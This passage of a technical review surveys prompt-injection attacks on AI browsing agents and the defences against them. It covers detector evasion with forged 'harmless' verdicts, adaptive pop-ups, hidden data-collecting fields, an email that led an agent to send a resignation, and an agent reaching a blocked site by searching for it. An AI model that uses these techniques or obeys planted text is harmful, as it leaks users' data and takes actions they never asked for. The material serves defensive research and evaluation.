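A month later, much of the same team tried a subtler approach in *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They planted text that imitated a detector's finished answer, with a verdict of "harmless" already filled in. When this text was in the HTML of their test pages, the share of attacks that the larger WebAgentGuard caught fell from 85.2% to 22.9%. The earlier result showed only that the detector could resist one clumsy command, not attacks on it in general.

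WARD's training has three stages. Its first dataset contains about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, with attacks in the HTML, the screenshot or both. The second stage adds text aimed at the detector. In the third, another model writes attacks using the detector's reasoning and a record of what worked on each site. A separate checker discards attacks that are unrealistic or no longer harmful, and the detector trains on the remaining attacks that it missed. The cycle then repeats with the improved detector.

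Without the second stage, WARD's smaller version caught only 35.2% of the attacks in one outside benchmark when a false answer was in the HTML. With it, both versions caught every attack in all five test sets, wherever the false answer was. For the smaller version, the third stage reduced the share of pages on which an adaptive attacker succeeded from 28.8% to 5.6%. However, this attacker used the same method as the one in training, although on new sites and with more attempts.

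The WARD tests also show that a detector can do much worse on attacks from outside its own benchmark. BrowseSafe caught 19.4% of the attacks on WARD's test pages, compared with 84.1% on its own benchmark. Part of the gap is probably because BrowseSafe reads only text, so it misses attacks that appear only in a screenshot.

On 802 ordinary tasks from the WebArena benchmark, with an agent running GPT-4o, the larger WARD model raised a false alarm at 0.25% of steps, compared with 13.1% for the larger WebAgentGuard model. WARD took about 2.4 seconds per step, less than the agents needed to choose an action. The WebAgentGuard paper reports 2 to 3 seconds for its own detector, but Cao and colleagues measured 9 to 10, which would leave many agents waiting for its result.

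WARD did much worse against the adaptive pop-ups described in the first section, which are the work of a different group, also Zhang and colleagues. These attacks compromised agents protected by the larger WARD about nine times in ten. Retraining WARD on such attacks cut their success to zero but raised false alarms from 1.1% to 38.9% in one case and 76.7% in another.

The reason may be that the pop-ups look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, and only the address behind the button is malicious. WARD's developers keep a page's text and the names of its HTML tags, so the detector probably never receives that address. Without it, the detector has little to distinguish malicious notices from genuine ones, and can catch them only by flagging genuine notices too. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved for summaries also applies here. A detector that received the address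 could at least check whether the button leads to another site.

### Attacks that give no orders

Some injections contain no command at all. An attacker can add a form field that looks like part of the page and collects the user's personal details, and the agent may fill it in because it seems necessary for the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, had two people label whether each of 991 malicious pieces of text contained an explicit instruction. They then tested 12 detection methods on text and images. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied refunds by coding agents.)

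| Attack | Explicit instruction? | Share caught by PromptArmor | Share caught if any text detector's flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page elements that collect personal data | Yes | 91.9% | 100% |
| The same kind of attack | No | 0% | 0% |
| Altered product images that produce misleading captions | Yes | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| The same kind of attack | No | 0% | 8.3% |
| Hostile comments and bug reports | Yes | 60.7% | 60.7% |
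| Pop-ups with extra text around the instruction | Yes | 0.9% | 1.4% |

PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction, was the best single text detector. It failed completely on text without one, which is unsurprising given the question. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the hostile comments by hand to remove the explicit instructions but keep their purpose, the share it caught fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. (The starting figure differs from the one in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

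Screenshots helped GPT-4o detect the pop-ups, and it caught 75% of them. But it caught none of the pages in which an attacker had changed individual pixels to steer the agent. This method requires access to the agent's model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that WARD may also miss such attacks.

Training on one kind of attack didn't help much with others. A simple text classifier trained on hostile comments caught 90% of new ones and none of the other attacks. The study doesn't include BrowseSafe-Guard or WARD, and all the detectors it tests are older or simpler, so its exact rates are a poor guide to how current products perform. But the weakness isn't limited to old models, because many detectors look for instructions to the agent, and a false price or account number isn't an instruction.

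### False alarms over 50 pages

Small error rates add up when an agent reads many pages. The following example uses invented numbers, although its two detector settings resemble BrowseSafe-Guard's performance on Markdown at two thresholds. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and reads 50 pages for each, and one page in a thousand is hostile. The agent then reads 49,950 clean pages and 50 hostile ones.

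| | Strict threshold for flagging | Loose threshold for flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pages flagged | 1% | 7% |
| Hostile pages flagged | 84% | 94% |
| False alarms in 1,000 tasks | About 500 | About 3,500 |
| Attacks caught | 42 | 47 |
| Attacks missed | 8 | 3 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| Tasks with at least one false alarm | 39.5% | 97.3% |

The loose threshold catches five more attacks but raises about 3,000 more false alarms, or 600 for each extra attack. Even with the strict threshold, more than nine alarms in ten are false, because clean pages are far more common than hostile ones. A user asked about every alarm would probably stop reading the questions. If the system blocked the pages instead, the agent would lose at least one page it might need in two out of five tasks.

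The last row assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice, a detector that wrongly flags one page of a website will often flag others with the same help text or layout. This clustering would leave more tasks undisturbed but could make some websites almost unusable. The WebArena results suggest that it occurs. Tasks there averaged about 9.5 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 13.1% per step would disrupt about 74% of tasks if alarms were independent, but the agent lost only 7.9% of them. The loss was probably also small because the agent would have failed some of the disrupted tasks anyway.

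Dividing a page into pieces has the same effect on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues calculate that a detector that wrongly flags 2.48% of comments will flag about 15.5% of clean pages if pages average 6.7 comments. BrowseSafe rejects a page when any chunk looks suspicious, so it carries the same risk on long pages.

### One missed page

The user may lose a page or a task to a false alarm, but a missed attack can affect every later step. If the detector misses a hostile page at step 5 of a 50-step task, the planted text can stay in the context for the remaining 45 steps. Judging every later page correctly won't remove that text, because the detector checks new pages and not what is already in the context.

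In the kettle errand, suppose the detector fails to flag the hostile review at Shop A, which contains a request for recent emails. When the agent opens the user's webmail at step 4, the detector checks the inbox and correctly flags nothing, but the review is still in the agent's context. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even very low failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking.

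Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the BrowseSafe detector allows a page with some uncertainty, it could send that uncertainty to a second check on the agent's later tool calls, which would then apply a stricter standard. In the errand, a slightly suspicious review at step 1 could lead to closer inspection of the email at step 5. They have not measured how much this would help, and it would not help with a page that the detector had classified as clean with high confidence.

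## Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in the browser

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each combine a detector with other safeguards in their browsing agents. Some of these safeguards can still help after planted text gets past the detector. Whether a safeguard can do this depends largely on when it acts.

| When it acts | Safeguard | Product | Effect on planted text from an earlier page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before text enters the context | Site permissions | Claude | None once the agent has read the page |
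| Before text enters the context | Running the agent logged out | ChatGPT Atlas | The text stays, but the agent has no access to the user's accounts |
| Before text enters the context | Limits on which origins the agent may read | Gemini in Chrome | Keeps unrelated private pages away from the text |
| As text enters the context | Scanning pages and tool results | Claude, Gemini in Chrome | None if the scan missed it |
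| While text is in the context | Trained resistance | All three | Applies at every step but can fail at any of them |
| While text is in the context | Marking untrusted text | Gemini in Chrome | Lasts until the agent restates the text in its own words |
| At the moment of action | A critic or action classifier | Gemini in Chrome, Claude | Checks the action, whichever page prompted it |
| At the moment of action | Limits on which origins the agent may act on | Gemini in Chrome | Blocks actions on other sites |
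| At the moment of action | User confirmation | All three | Helps if the user spots the problem |
| At the moment of action | Pausing when the user leaves a sensitive tab | ChatGPT Atlas | Delays the action until the user returns |

### How Anthropic protects Claude

Anthropic's first defence is to train Claude to resist injections. In November 2025, the company said it does this with reinforcement learning, planting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude for recognizing them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. Claude reads its whole context at every step, so this resistance still applies long after the agent has left a hostile page.

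A new model can be less resistant to prompt injection than the one before it. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work, although its other safeguards compensated for this in practice. Opus 4.8 can also answer in place of the newer Claude Fable 5.1 when a request triggers a filter for dangerous biology or hacking. An attacker could therefore plant text about hacking to try to move the agent to the older model. In tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the switch made no visible difference to how often attacks succeeded. One attack in 1,653 succeeded after a switch, and four in 5,471 without one.

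Anthropic also scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When the scan finds an attack, Anthropic guides Claude's behaviour with what it calls an intervention. Perplexity's BrowseSafe, by comparison, removes a flagged page from the agent's history. If Anthropic's intervention leaves the page there and only warns Claude, the warning has to keep working at every later step.

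In the November 2025 tests, an automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. It succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 without these safeguards, 7.6% with the original version and 1.4% with the improved one. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The original safeguards did little for either model. Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and the intervention, so the figures don't show which change mattered more.

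Anthropic has since added a classifier that, in a setting called auto mode, blocks tool calls that look dangerous, including those that control the browser. Other classifiers, which Anthropic calls probes, inspect incoming tool results. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently to succeed. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But both layers may miss the same attack. A forged invoice written in ordinary business language contains no suspicious command for the probes to find, and the classifier may allow the payment because paying invoices is a normal task for an agent.

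Site permissions don't depend on recognizing an attack. When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to individual sites, and Anthropic blocked some categories of site entirely, including financial services. An agent without access to a bank's site can't read the user's balance there, whatever instructions it finds on another page. In the kettle errand, however, the user would have to grant access to both shops and her webmail, which is enough access for an attack through a hostile review.

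Anthropic also employs people to attack its browser agent, because it finds that they consistently think of more creative attacks than automated systems. With Opus 4.8, it ran its first live bug bounty for prompt injection, which lasted a week. This work protects users only when Anthropic uses the testers' findings as training data or to improve a classifier.

### What Anthropic's attack rates measure

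Anthropic has published many attack success rates, but the attackers and the number of attempts differ between them. The Opus 4.6 figures in the table are from VentureBeat's report on that model's system card. Fable 5.1 is the newest model in the table, and Anthropic released its successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| Model | Attacker | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
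|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic's automated attacker, in a browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Attacks on an agent using a graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% chance of at least one success | 57.1% |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Fixed attacks from Gray Swan's public contests | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not measured |
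| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Gray Swan's trained attacker, on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |

In the last row, with the probes on, the attacker succeeded in about one attempt in fifty but broke 45% of the scenarios at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 98% of them. Fable 5.1 therefore resisted well in some scenarios and poorly in others. The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is also a share of attempts, so it doesn't measure how many of the test environments a persistent attacker could break.

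Gray Swan is a security firm that runs contests in which people write injections to make agents leak data, destroy it or transfer money. It built the fixed benchmark with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, choosing 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. The attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was highest, at 4.1%, on tasks where the agent clicks around a screen, which are the most relevant to a browsing agent. It was 0.3% on coding tasks and zero on tasks that used only tools.

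Fixed attacks favour models that the contestants never attacked. Anthropic acknowledges that models targeted in the contests usually score worse, because the attacks fit them better, and it reports results only for models that were not targets. The rates also depend on which attacks are included. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5. In September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, the model's rate was 4.8%.

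The two Gray Swan tests also rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks, but on coding tasks without probes, the trained attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, did best at 0.3%. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and didn't retrain it for the new ones, so the differences may partly reflect how closely each model resembles those earlier models.

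According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These scenarios are unlikely to be a random sample of real attacks, but even if they were, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. For the browser test in the September card, Anthropic generated attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. Some still succeeded when the newer models had no additional safeguards, but a model that stops all of them could still fail against attacks written for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

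Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers can't practise on the exact target and risk detection if they keep trying. That is true of an attack on one company's private system, but anyone can install a browser extension and practise on it, and attackers can try many users at once. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt, it would succeed about once on average.

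On the fixed benchmark, all the Claude models did much better than their competitors. After 15 attempts, the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2%, and most competitors were between 24% and 53%. But with the injections from real websites in BrowseSafe++, Claude Sonnet 5 was far more likely than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to follow an attack it had recognized. This may be because Gray Swan's attacks are all designed to cause serious harm, while injections on real websites may contain requests that seem too minor to refuse. A company's ranking on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which browser is safest.

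### ChatGPT Atlas and an attacker that learns

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it trains a language model to attack the agent in Atlas. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can revise the injection several times before its final attempt, and reinforcement learning rewards it if that attempt succeeds. Outside attackers can't normally see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

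In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent opened the planted email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's resignation to the head of the company. OpenAI reported that after a security update the agent recognized the injection and warned the user.

AiNews' *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection With Automated Red Teaming* adds that the method finds multi-step exploits that traditional testing may miss. This supports the view that Lee and colleagues' multi-step injections failed because the attacks or the agents were weak, not because agents are hard to steer through several steps.

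When OpenAI's attacker finds a new attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the safeguards around the model. ITPro reports that Atlas received a newly trained model this way, along with what OpenAI calls a "rapid response loop" for finding and fixing flaws. A fast loop shortens the time in which a known attack works, but it doesn't address attacks that OpenAI's attacker hasn't found. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

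In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A browsing agent mostly faces the second kind of attack, so a low failure rate on direct attacks shouldn't reassure its users much. GPT-5.6 is older than GPT-6 Astra, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

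### Limiting what a misled agent can do

In March 2026 OpenAI put more emphasis on limiting damage. According to a summary by Penligent, a security company, OpenAI said that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception con artists use on people. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to count on identifying every malicious input, and to design agents so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm. Banks similarly cap what one clerk can pay out, because even an honest clerk can be deceived.

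Atlas had some safeguards of this kind when OpenAI launched it in October 2025. Users could run the agent logged out, so it visited websites without their accounts. This suits the first part of the kettle errand, because anyone can read a shop's prices. The user could then write to her sister about the cheaper offer herself, or have the agent do it in a new session with access to her webmail. Starting a new session would keep the hostile review out of the context that contains her emails.

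Logged-out use rules out tasks such as answering email or rebooking a flight, and it doesn't protect data the user types into the request. An agent given a user's address for a delivery quote can still send it to the wrong site.

For tasks that do need a login, Atlas paused on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. If the user left the tab, the agent stopped until they came back. Unlike tool removal, the pause stopped the agent on a page it was still using. But neither measure cleared the context, so when the user returned, the agent continued with the same planted text and the same plan.

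The pause also depends on a watching user being able to intervene in time. An agent can fill in and submit a form in a few seconds, and a transfer to a false account number looks like any other transfer on the screen. Watching also means giving up one of the main benefits of an agent, being able to do something else while it works. That may be acceptable for an occasional bank payment but not for an hour of sorting email.

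### Chrome's critic and its limits on origins

Google assumes that page content can mislead Gemini's planner, the model that chooses the next action in Chrome. Google calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read untrusted pages. Google uses spotlighting to direct the planner to prefer instructions from the user and the system over anything on a page. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the planner's decisions.

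The critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing*, the critic receives only metadata about the action, so a hostile page can't mislead it too. Because it checks every action, it applies equally to text planted on the current page and on one the agent left ten steps ago. It is one of the few safeguards in the three products that directly address the exposure that remains over many steps.

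Suppose the hostile review in the kettle errand makes the planner try to send the user's recent emails to a stranger. The critic should veto this, because the user never mentioned the recipient. If the review only changes the price, the planner proposes an email to the sister about a kettle, which is exactly what the user asked for. The critic has no grounds to veto that email, and it can't detect the wrong price because it doesn't read the shops' pages.

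Deciding how much the critic should see is difficult. If it saw only the recipient and the type of action, it would miss private data in the body of an otherwise normal message. Showing it the full draft would let it detect that data, but the misled planner that wrote the draft may have copied planted text into it. The attacker could then use that text to pass instructions to the critic.

Actions can also look reasonable one at a time, like the restaurant search that Trail of Bits used to reveal a user's city. A critic would probably detect that such a search was unrelated to buying a kettle, but the problem would be harder to detect if the user had asked for a restaurant.

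Chrome's other main safeguard limits the agent to origins that are relevant to the task, and lets it click and type on only some of them. The rest are read-only. In the errand, both shops could be read-only and the webmail writable. When a user asks for a summary of a Reddit page, Reddit could be read-only, which would have stopped the agent in Brave's attack from posting the passcode as a reply. The safeguard depends on the right origins being chosen, and a model makes part of that choice.

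Google has said less than Anthropic about how often attacks succeed. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family yet, but VentureBeat noted in February 2026 that the system card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack success rates. Gray Swan measured the 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash through the model's public service, which may have included extra safeguards. That figure is a poor guide to Chrome, where the critic and the origin limits might stop many attacks that fool the planner.

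Developers who build agents on Gemini don't automatically get all of these protections. Google's *Computer use* lists a scan that checks screenshots for hidden instructions, but the developer has to turn it on, so two agents running the same Gemini model can have very different protection.

### Marking untrusted text

In June 2026 Google published advice for developers whose agents use WebMCP tools, comparing two forms of spotlighting. In one, called delimiting, the harness puts a tag or an unusual string of characters before and after outsiders' text. This adds few tokens and is easy to read when something goes wrong. But an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in a review, for example, so that the rest of the review appears to be outside the untrusted part. Google considers delimiting suitable only for low-risk uses.

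The other method is Base64, a standard encoding that turns every three bytes of text into four characters from a fixed set of letters, digits and symbols. A shop's page becomes a long string that looks like nonsense, and the model has to decode it. A closing tag hidden in a review gets encoded with everything else, so it can't end the marked section. Google recommends Base64 for high-risk uses and estimates that it adds about 33% to the length and the token count. The token count could grow by more than that, because a common English word is often a single token but usually takes several in Base64.

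Base64 protects the boundary around the text, but the model still has to read what the text says to find the price. Google's sample instructions tell the model to decode the content for evaluation only and never to follow commands in it, so the defence again depends on whether the model obeys. Decoding may also create a new risk, because a model that writes out the decoded page in its reasoning puts the planted text in its own output, outside any marking. Ye and colleagues found that text in the style of a model's reasoning can register as reasoning even when it's marked as something else, so this risk deserves testing.

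Google also advises developers to spotlight the output of any tool that carries WebMCP's untrusted-content hint. A hostile site can leave the hint out, so an agent that spotlights only hinted output would treat that site's text as more trustworthy than text carrying the hint. Google's sample instructions avoid this by classifying everything WebMCP returns as untrusted.

Google advises setting a token limit on tool results. The harness rejects any result over the limit, which keeps its text out of the context. This would stop an attacker from flooding the agent with filler. If the harness also applied the limit to tool descriptions, a low enough limit could have blocked the descriptions of about 1,200 words in the study of changing WebMCP tools. It won't stop a single malicious sentence, which fits within any useful limit. The limit might also block legitimate results, such as a shop's list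 of 200 kettles.

Google also recommends running a classifier on page content, tool descriptions and tool results, and returning an error to the agent when a result contains an injection. It suggests adding a critic that checks whether a tool call matches the user's request and includes only the personal data the tool needs. The second check would help with the discount tool from the WebMCP section, which asked for "any relevant messages". A shop doesn't need the user's messages to look up a discount, so the critic should reject a call that includes them.

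However, a WebMCP critic is less isolated than Google's description suggests. It evaluates a call by the tool's name and inputs, and the page sets the name. In the Phalanx tests, tool names that sounded like essential steps misled agents, and such names could mislead a critic too.

### Asking the user

All three companies' agents ask the user to approve some actions. According to Chrome's rules, as quoted by 9to5Google, ordinary software checks the address against a list of sensitive sites before the agent opens a banking or medical site, so Chrome asks for approval even if a page has completely misled the model. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or let the user take the next step. That wording suggests that this pause, unlike the address check, depends at least partly on a model recognizing that the action is important.

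Chrome asks the user about a banking site before the agent has read any private data there, which is when LayerX recommends asking. Chrome also asks before it signs in with a saved password, and it doesn't show the password to the model. Planted text therefore can't make the model reveal a saved password, but it could still lead the agent to misuse the account after the user has approved the login.

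People get used to approving requests, partly because attacks are rare. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a week and one request in a thousand results from an attack, the user would meet the first bad request after about 25 weeks on average, having approved nearly a thousand harmless ones. Asking less often would help, but each request would then have to cover more. For example, a user who approves "send the email" at the start of the kettle errand hasn't seen what the email will contain.

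A request can also mislead a careful user. If the agent treats a false audit claim as true, as it did in some of the Phalanx runs, it will probably describe the transfer as a required correction. The user has little reason to doubt this, since the explanation is sensible and the assistant has usually been right.

The browser could reduce this problem by writing the request itself. It would show the recipient, the amount and the exact text of the message, taken from the form that the agent is about to submit, and leave out the agent's explanation. The user could then notice an unfamiliar address. But a user who has never paid this landlord won't know whether the account number is right, and may miss one private sentence in a long, otherwise harmless email.

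WebMCP makes it harder for an agent to decide when to ask the user for approval. Google advises developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise. But a hostile page can mark any tool as read-only, so a safer agent would accept the hint only on sites it already trusts and ask about tools on other sites. The user would then get more questions on the sites they know least about.

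Auto mode in Claude Code instead relies on a classifier to block dangerous calls, so the user doesn't have to approve calls one by one. The classifier checks the thousandth request as thoroughly as the first, but an attack that gets past it once will probably work against every other user too, whereas people's mistakes vary more. A reasonable design would leave routine clicks to the classifier and require the user's approval for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to new recipients.

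When the user refuses an action that planted text prompted, the text stays in the agent's context. As the agent keeps trying to finish the task, it may find another way to do the same thing, perhaps one that doesn't require the user's approval. If the refused action had nothing to do with the user's request, the browser should treat the refusal as a sign that the context may contain an injection, and restart the task in a fresh one.

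## CELLMATE and limits on which websites an agent can reach

Some defences restrict what an agent can do even when it obeys a hostile page. Chrome's limits on origins work this way, but they only separate sites the agent may read from sites where it may also act. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also restricts what the agent can do within each site. It could let an agent comment on a bug report on GitLab, which hosts software projects, but stop it from deleting the project.

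### Why rules about clicks are brittle

Browsing agents mostly click, type and scroll. A rule written in terms of these actions might permit a click at the coordinates (246, 1023) and forbid clicks elsewhere, but the button at that spot could open an email on one screen and delete it on another. Meng and colleagues call this mismatch between a rule's purpose and what it can express the "semantic gap".

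Forbidding an agent to open a particular web address doesn't work well either. In an earlier attack on OpenAI's Operator agent, text in a GitHub bug report sent the agent to Hacker News to copy the logged-in user's private email address and pass it to the attacker. When Meng and colleagues blocked the open-source agent Browser Use from visiting Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. An attacker can also change a page after the agent has looked at it, so that a permitted click lands on a different button.

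CELLMATE is a Chrome extension that checks each HTTP request before it leaves the browser. An HTTP request is a message that asks a website for a page (usually with the method GET) or submits something to it (usually with POST). An action that changes something on a website almost always sends one, however the agent reaches the button. On GitLab, for example, adding an SSH key, which can give its holder access to the user's code, sends a POST request to one particular address. CELLMATE works with any agent because its checks don't depend on what the agent clicked or why.

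### From a task to a policy

CELLMATE needs each website to have an agent sitemap, which gives meaningful names to the site's important requests. In the sitemap for Amazon, a POST request to the checkout address is called PlaceOrder. The site's developers, or a trusted third party such as an employer's IT department, then write policies that allow a named action, deny it, or allow it conditionally. One Amazon policy allows PlaceOrder only up to a maximum total set for each task.

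When the user makes a request, a language model predicts which sites the task needs and chooses the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. The model receives the user's request and the policies but no web pages, so planted text can't influence its choice. The user reviews the policies before the agent starts, and they stay fixed unless the user changes them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to view their Amazon shopping cart and place the order if the total is under $50. The model selects a policy for viewing the cart and a conditional policy for placing an order, with a maximum of $50.

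| What the agent tries | Request | Name in the sitemap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cart | GET to the cart's address | ViewCart | Allowed |
| Add a product that planted text recommends | POST to the cart's address | UpdateCart | Blocked, because the task doesn't include changing the cart |
| Order at a total of $42 | POST to the checkout address | PlaceOrder | Allowed |
| Order at a total of $58 | POST to the checkout address | PlaceOrder | Blocked, because the total is too high |
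| Delete an email in Gmail | Request to another site | None | Blocked, because the policies cover only Amazon |

The order request doesn't contain the total, so CELLMATE reads it from the checkout page. It also makes the agent wait for each action to take effect. Otherwise, the agent could change a quantity and place the order before the page updated, and CELLMATE would check the old total. A limit of $50 per order would still permit two orders of $49, so a policy can count requests and allow only one.

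Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Three models from 2025 chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of the tasks in each category. In one failure, the user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist, and the model chose a policy for shopping carts with a price limit. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a maximum price, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of tasks. A missing policy interrupts the user's task, while an unnecessary one lets a misled agent do more. The user can correct either mistake if they notice it.

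CELLMATE grants no access if the user doesn't name a website. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but not "purchase a coffee maker". Users therefore can't ask an agent to find the cheapest kettle anywhere on the web.

### Twelve attacks on GitLab

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE with attacker goals from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. WASP's own attacks were too weak to test it properly. When the researchers ran them without CELLMATE, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. The researchers therefore wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the harmful steps for WASP's 12 GitLab goals, as a fully hijacked agent would. The goals included deleting a project, stealing an access token and giving the attacker access to the user's code.

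The user's tasks were to comment on a bug report and to upvote it. The model correctly selected policies for reading and writing bug reports, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. The scripts didn't have to persuade a model, so better wording wouldn't have helped an attacker.

However, all 12 goals required actions that the policies prohibited. WASP has 21 attacker goals, and Meng and colleagues left out the ones on Reddit, which are mostly phishing and harassment. Those attacks work by posting comments, which the user's own tasks also require, so CELLMATE would have allowed them. The researchers also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with CELLMATE running.

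CELLMATE added little delay. A test with 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300 entries. The added delay is 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per page, and the agent's model usually takes much longer than that to choose an action.

Writing and maintaining the sitemaps is probably a bigger burden. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries for GitLab by hand, and someone would have to update them as the site changed. CELLMATE doesn't protect users against actions missing from the sitemap. The researchers doubt that websites will soon offer tools for agents through MCP, since most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Websites may be just as slow to provide sitemaps, although outsiders can write them without the site's help. CELLMATE also doesn't inspect WebSockets, the continuous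 connections that many sites use for live updates.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that browsers should separate websites for agents, as the same-origin policy does for scripts. Their tests in early 2026 showed how much current products mix content from different websites. They built web pages that each named different animals liked by a fictional Alice, then asked each agent which animals she likes. If an agent named an animal that appeared only in an embedded frame, it must have read the frame.

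ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read frames from other origins. The other products read no frames, even from the same site, but one of them, Copilot in Microsoft Edge, read other open tabs without asking. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed animals that had appeared in pages and conversations throughout the experiment. A same-origin policy for agents would therefore have to cover frames, tabs and the agent's memory of past chats.

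An agent's memory can cause harm even without a prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a hypothetical fake bank website with a false phone number. The agent may recognize the site as fake when the user visits it, but forget where the number came from and repeat it when the user later asks how to call the bank.

Strict separation would break useful tasks. An agent couldn't include embedded content in a summary, combine information from several tabs or complete the kettle errand. Firefox's AI mode already comes close to strict separation. When the user presses a button, the browser sends the text of the main page to a chatbot that can't act on the page. Trail of Bits proposes blocking all requests once the context contains two origins. It would count search results as content from several origins and permit a search only when the context contains no origins, so an agent that had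 just searched for kettles couldn't open any of the results.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner outline a design that is not yet finished. They want browser makers to define precisely what pages and agents can send each other, run a separate agent for each origin, and record where all of an agent's information came from. The browser would track or limit what passes between origins, and only a person could take certain sensitive actions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also call for research on inferring which permissions a user intends to give, and for common standards across browsers. They welcome CELLMATE but object that it depends on correct policies and burdens web developers.

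Browser makers went through a similar redesign when they moved frames from different sites into separate processes and had to rebuild the feature that searches for a word on a page. But an agent often has to take information from one site and use it on another, which a word search doesn't require. For now, the paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers. On their project website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, because it can run its own JavaScript inside web pages.

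### Asking before data crosses between sites

Wang and colleagues built a less restrictive same-origin policy for agents, SOPGuard, into the open-source browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent calculates an average from figures on a bank's page, the average also gets the bank's label. When the agent tries to type text from one origin into a page from another, the browser stops it and asks the user to approve. Wang and colleagues compare this approval to the user copying and pasting the text by hand, which the ordinary same-origin policy permits.

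SOPGuard labels the agent's writing by prompting the agent's model to identify which earlier items each new text came from. Attaching every origin the agent has visited would be simpler, but after a few sites, almost anything it typed would trigger a question. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the model's list of origins had an average overlap of at least 95.5% with the human annotators' list, even when the agent had read pages from ten origins.

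SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in the researchers' standard tests. It made no significant difference to task completion, and tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. An adaptive attacker can try to convince the model that the text came only from the page where the agent is typing, and if it succeeds, SOPGuard does not ask the user. This made attacks only slightly more successful. The protection still depends on a model labelling text correctly, and Wang and colleagues warn that weaker models may not do this well enough.

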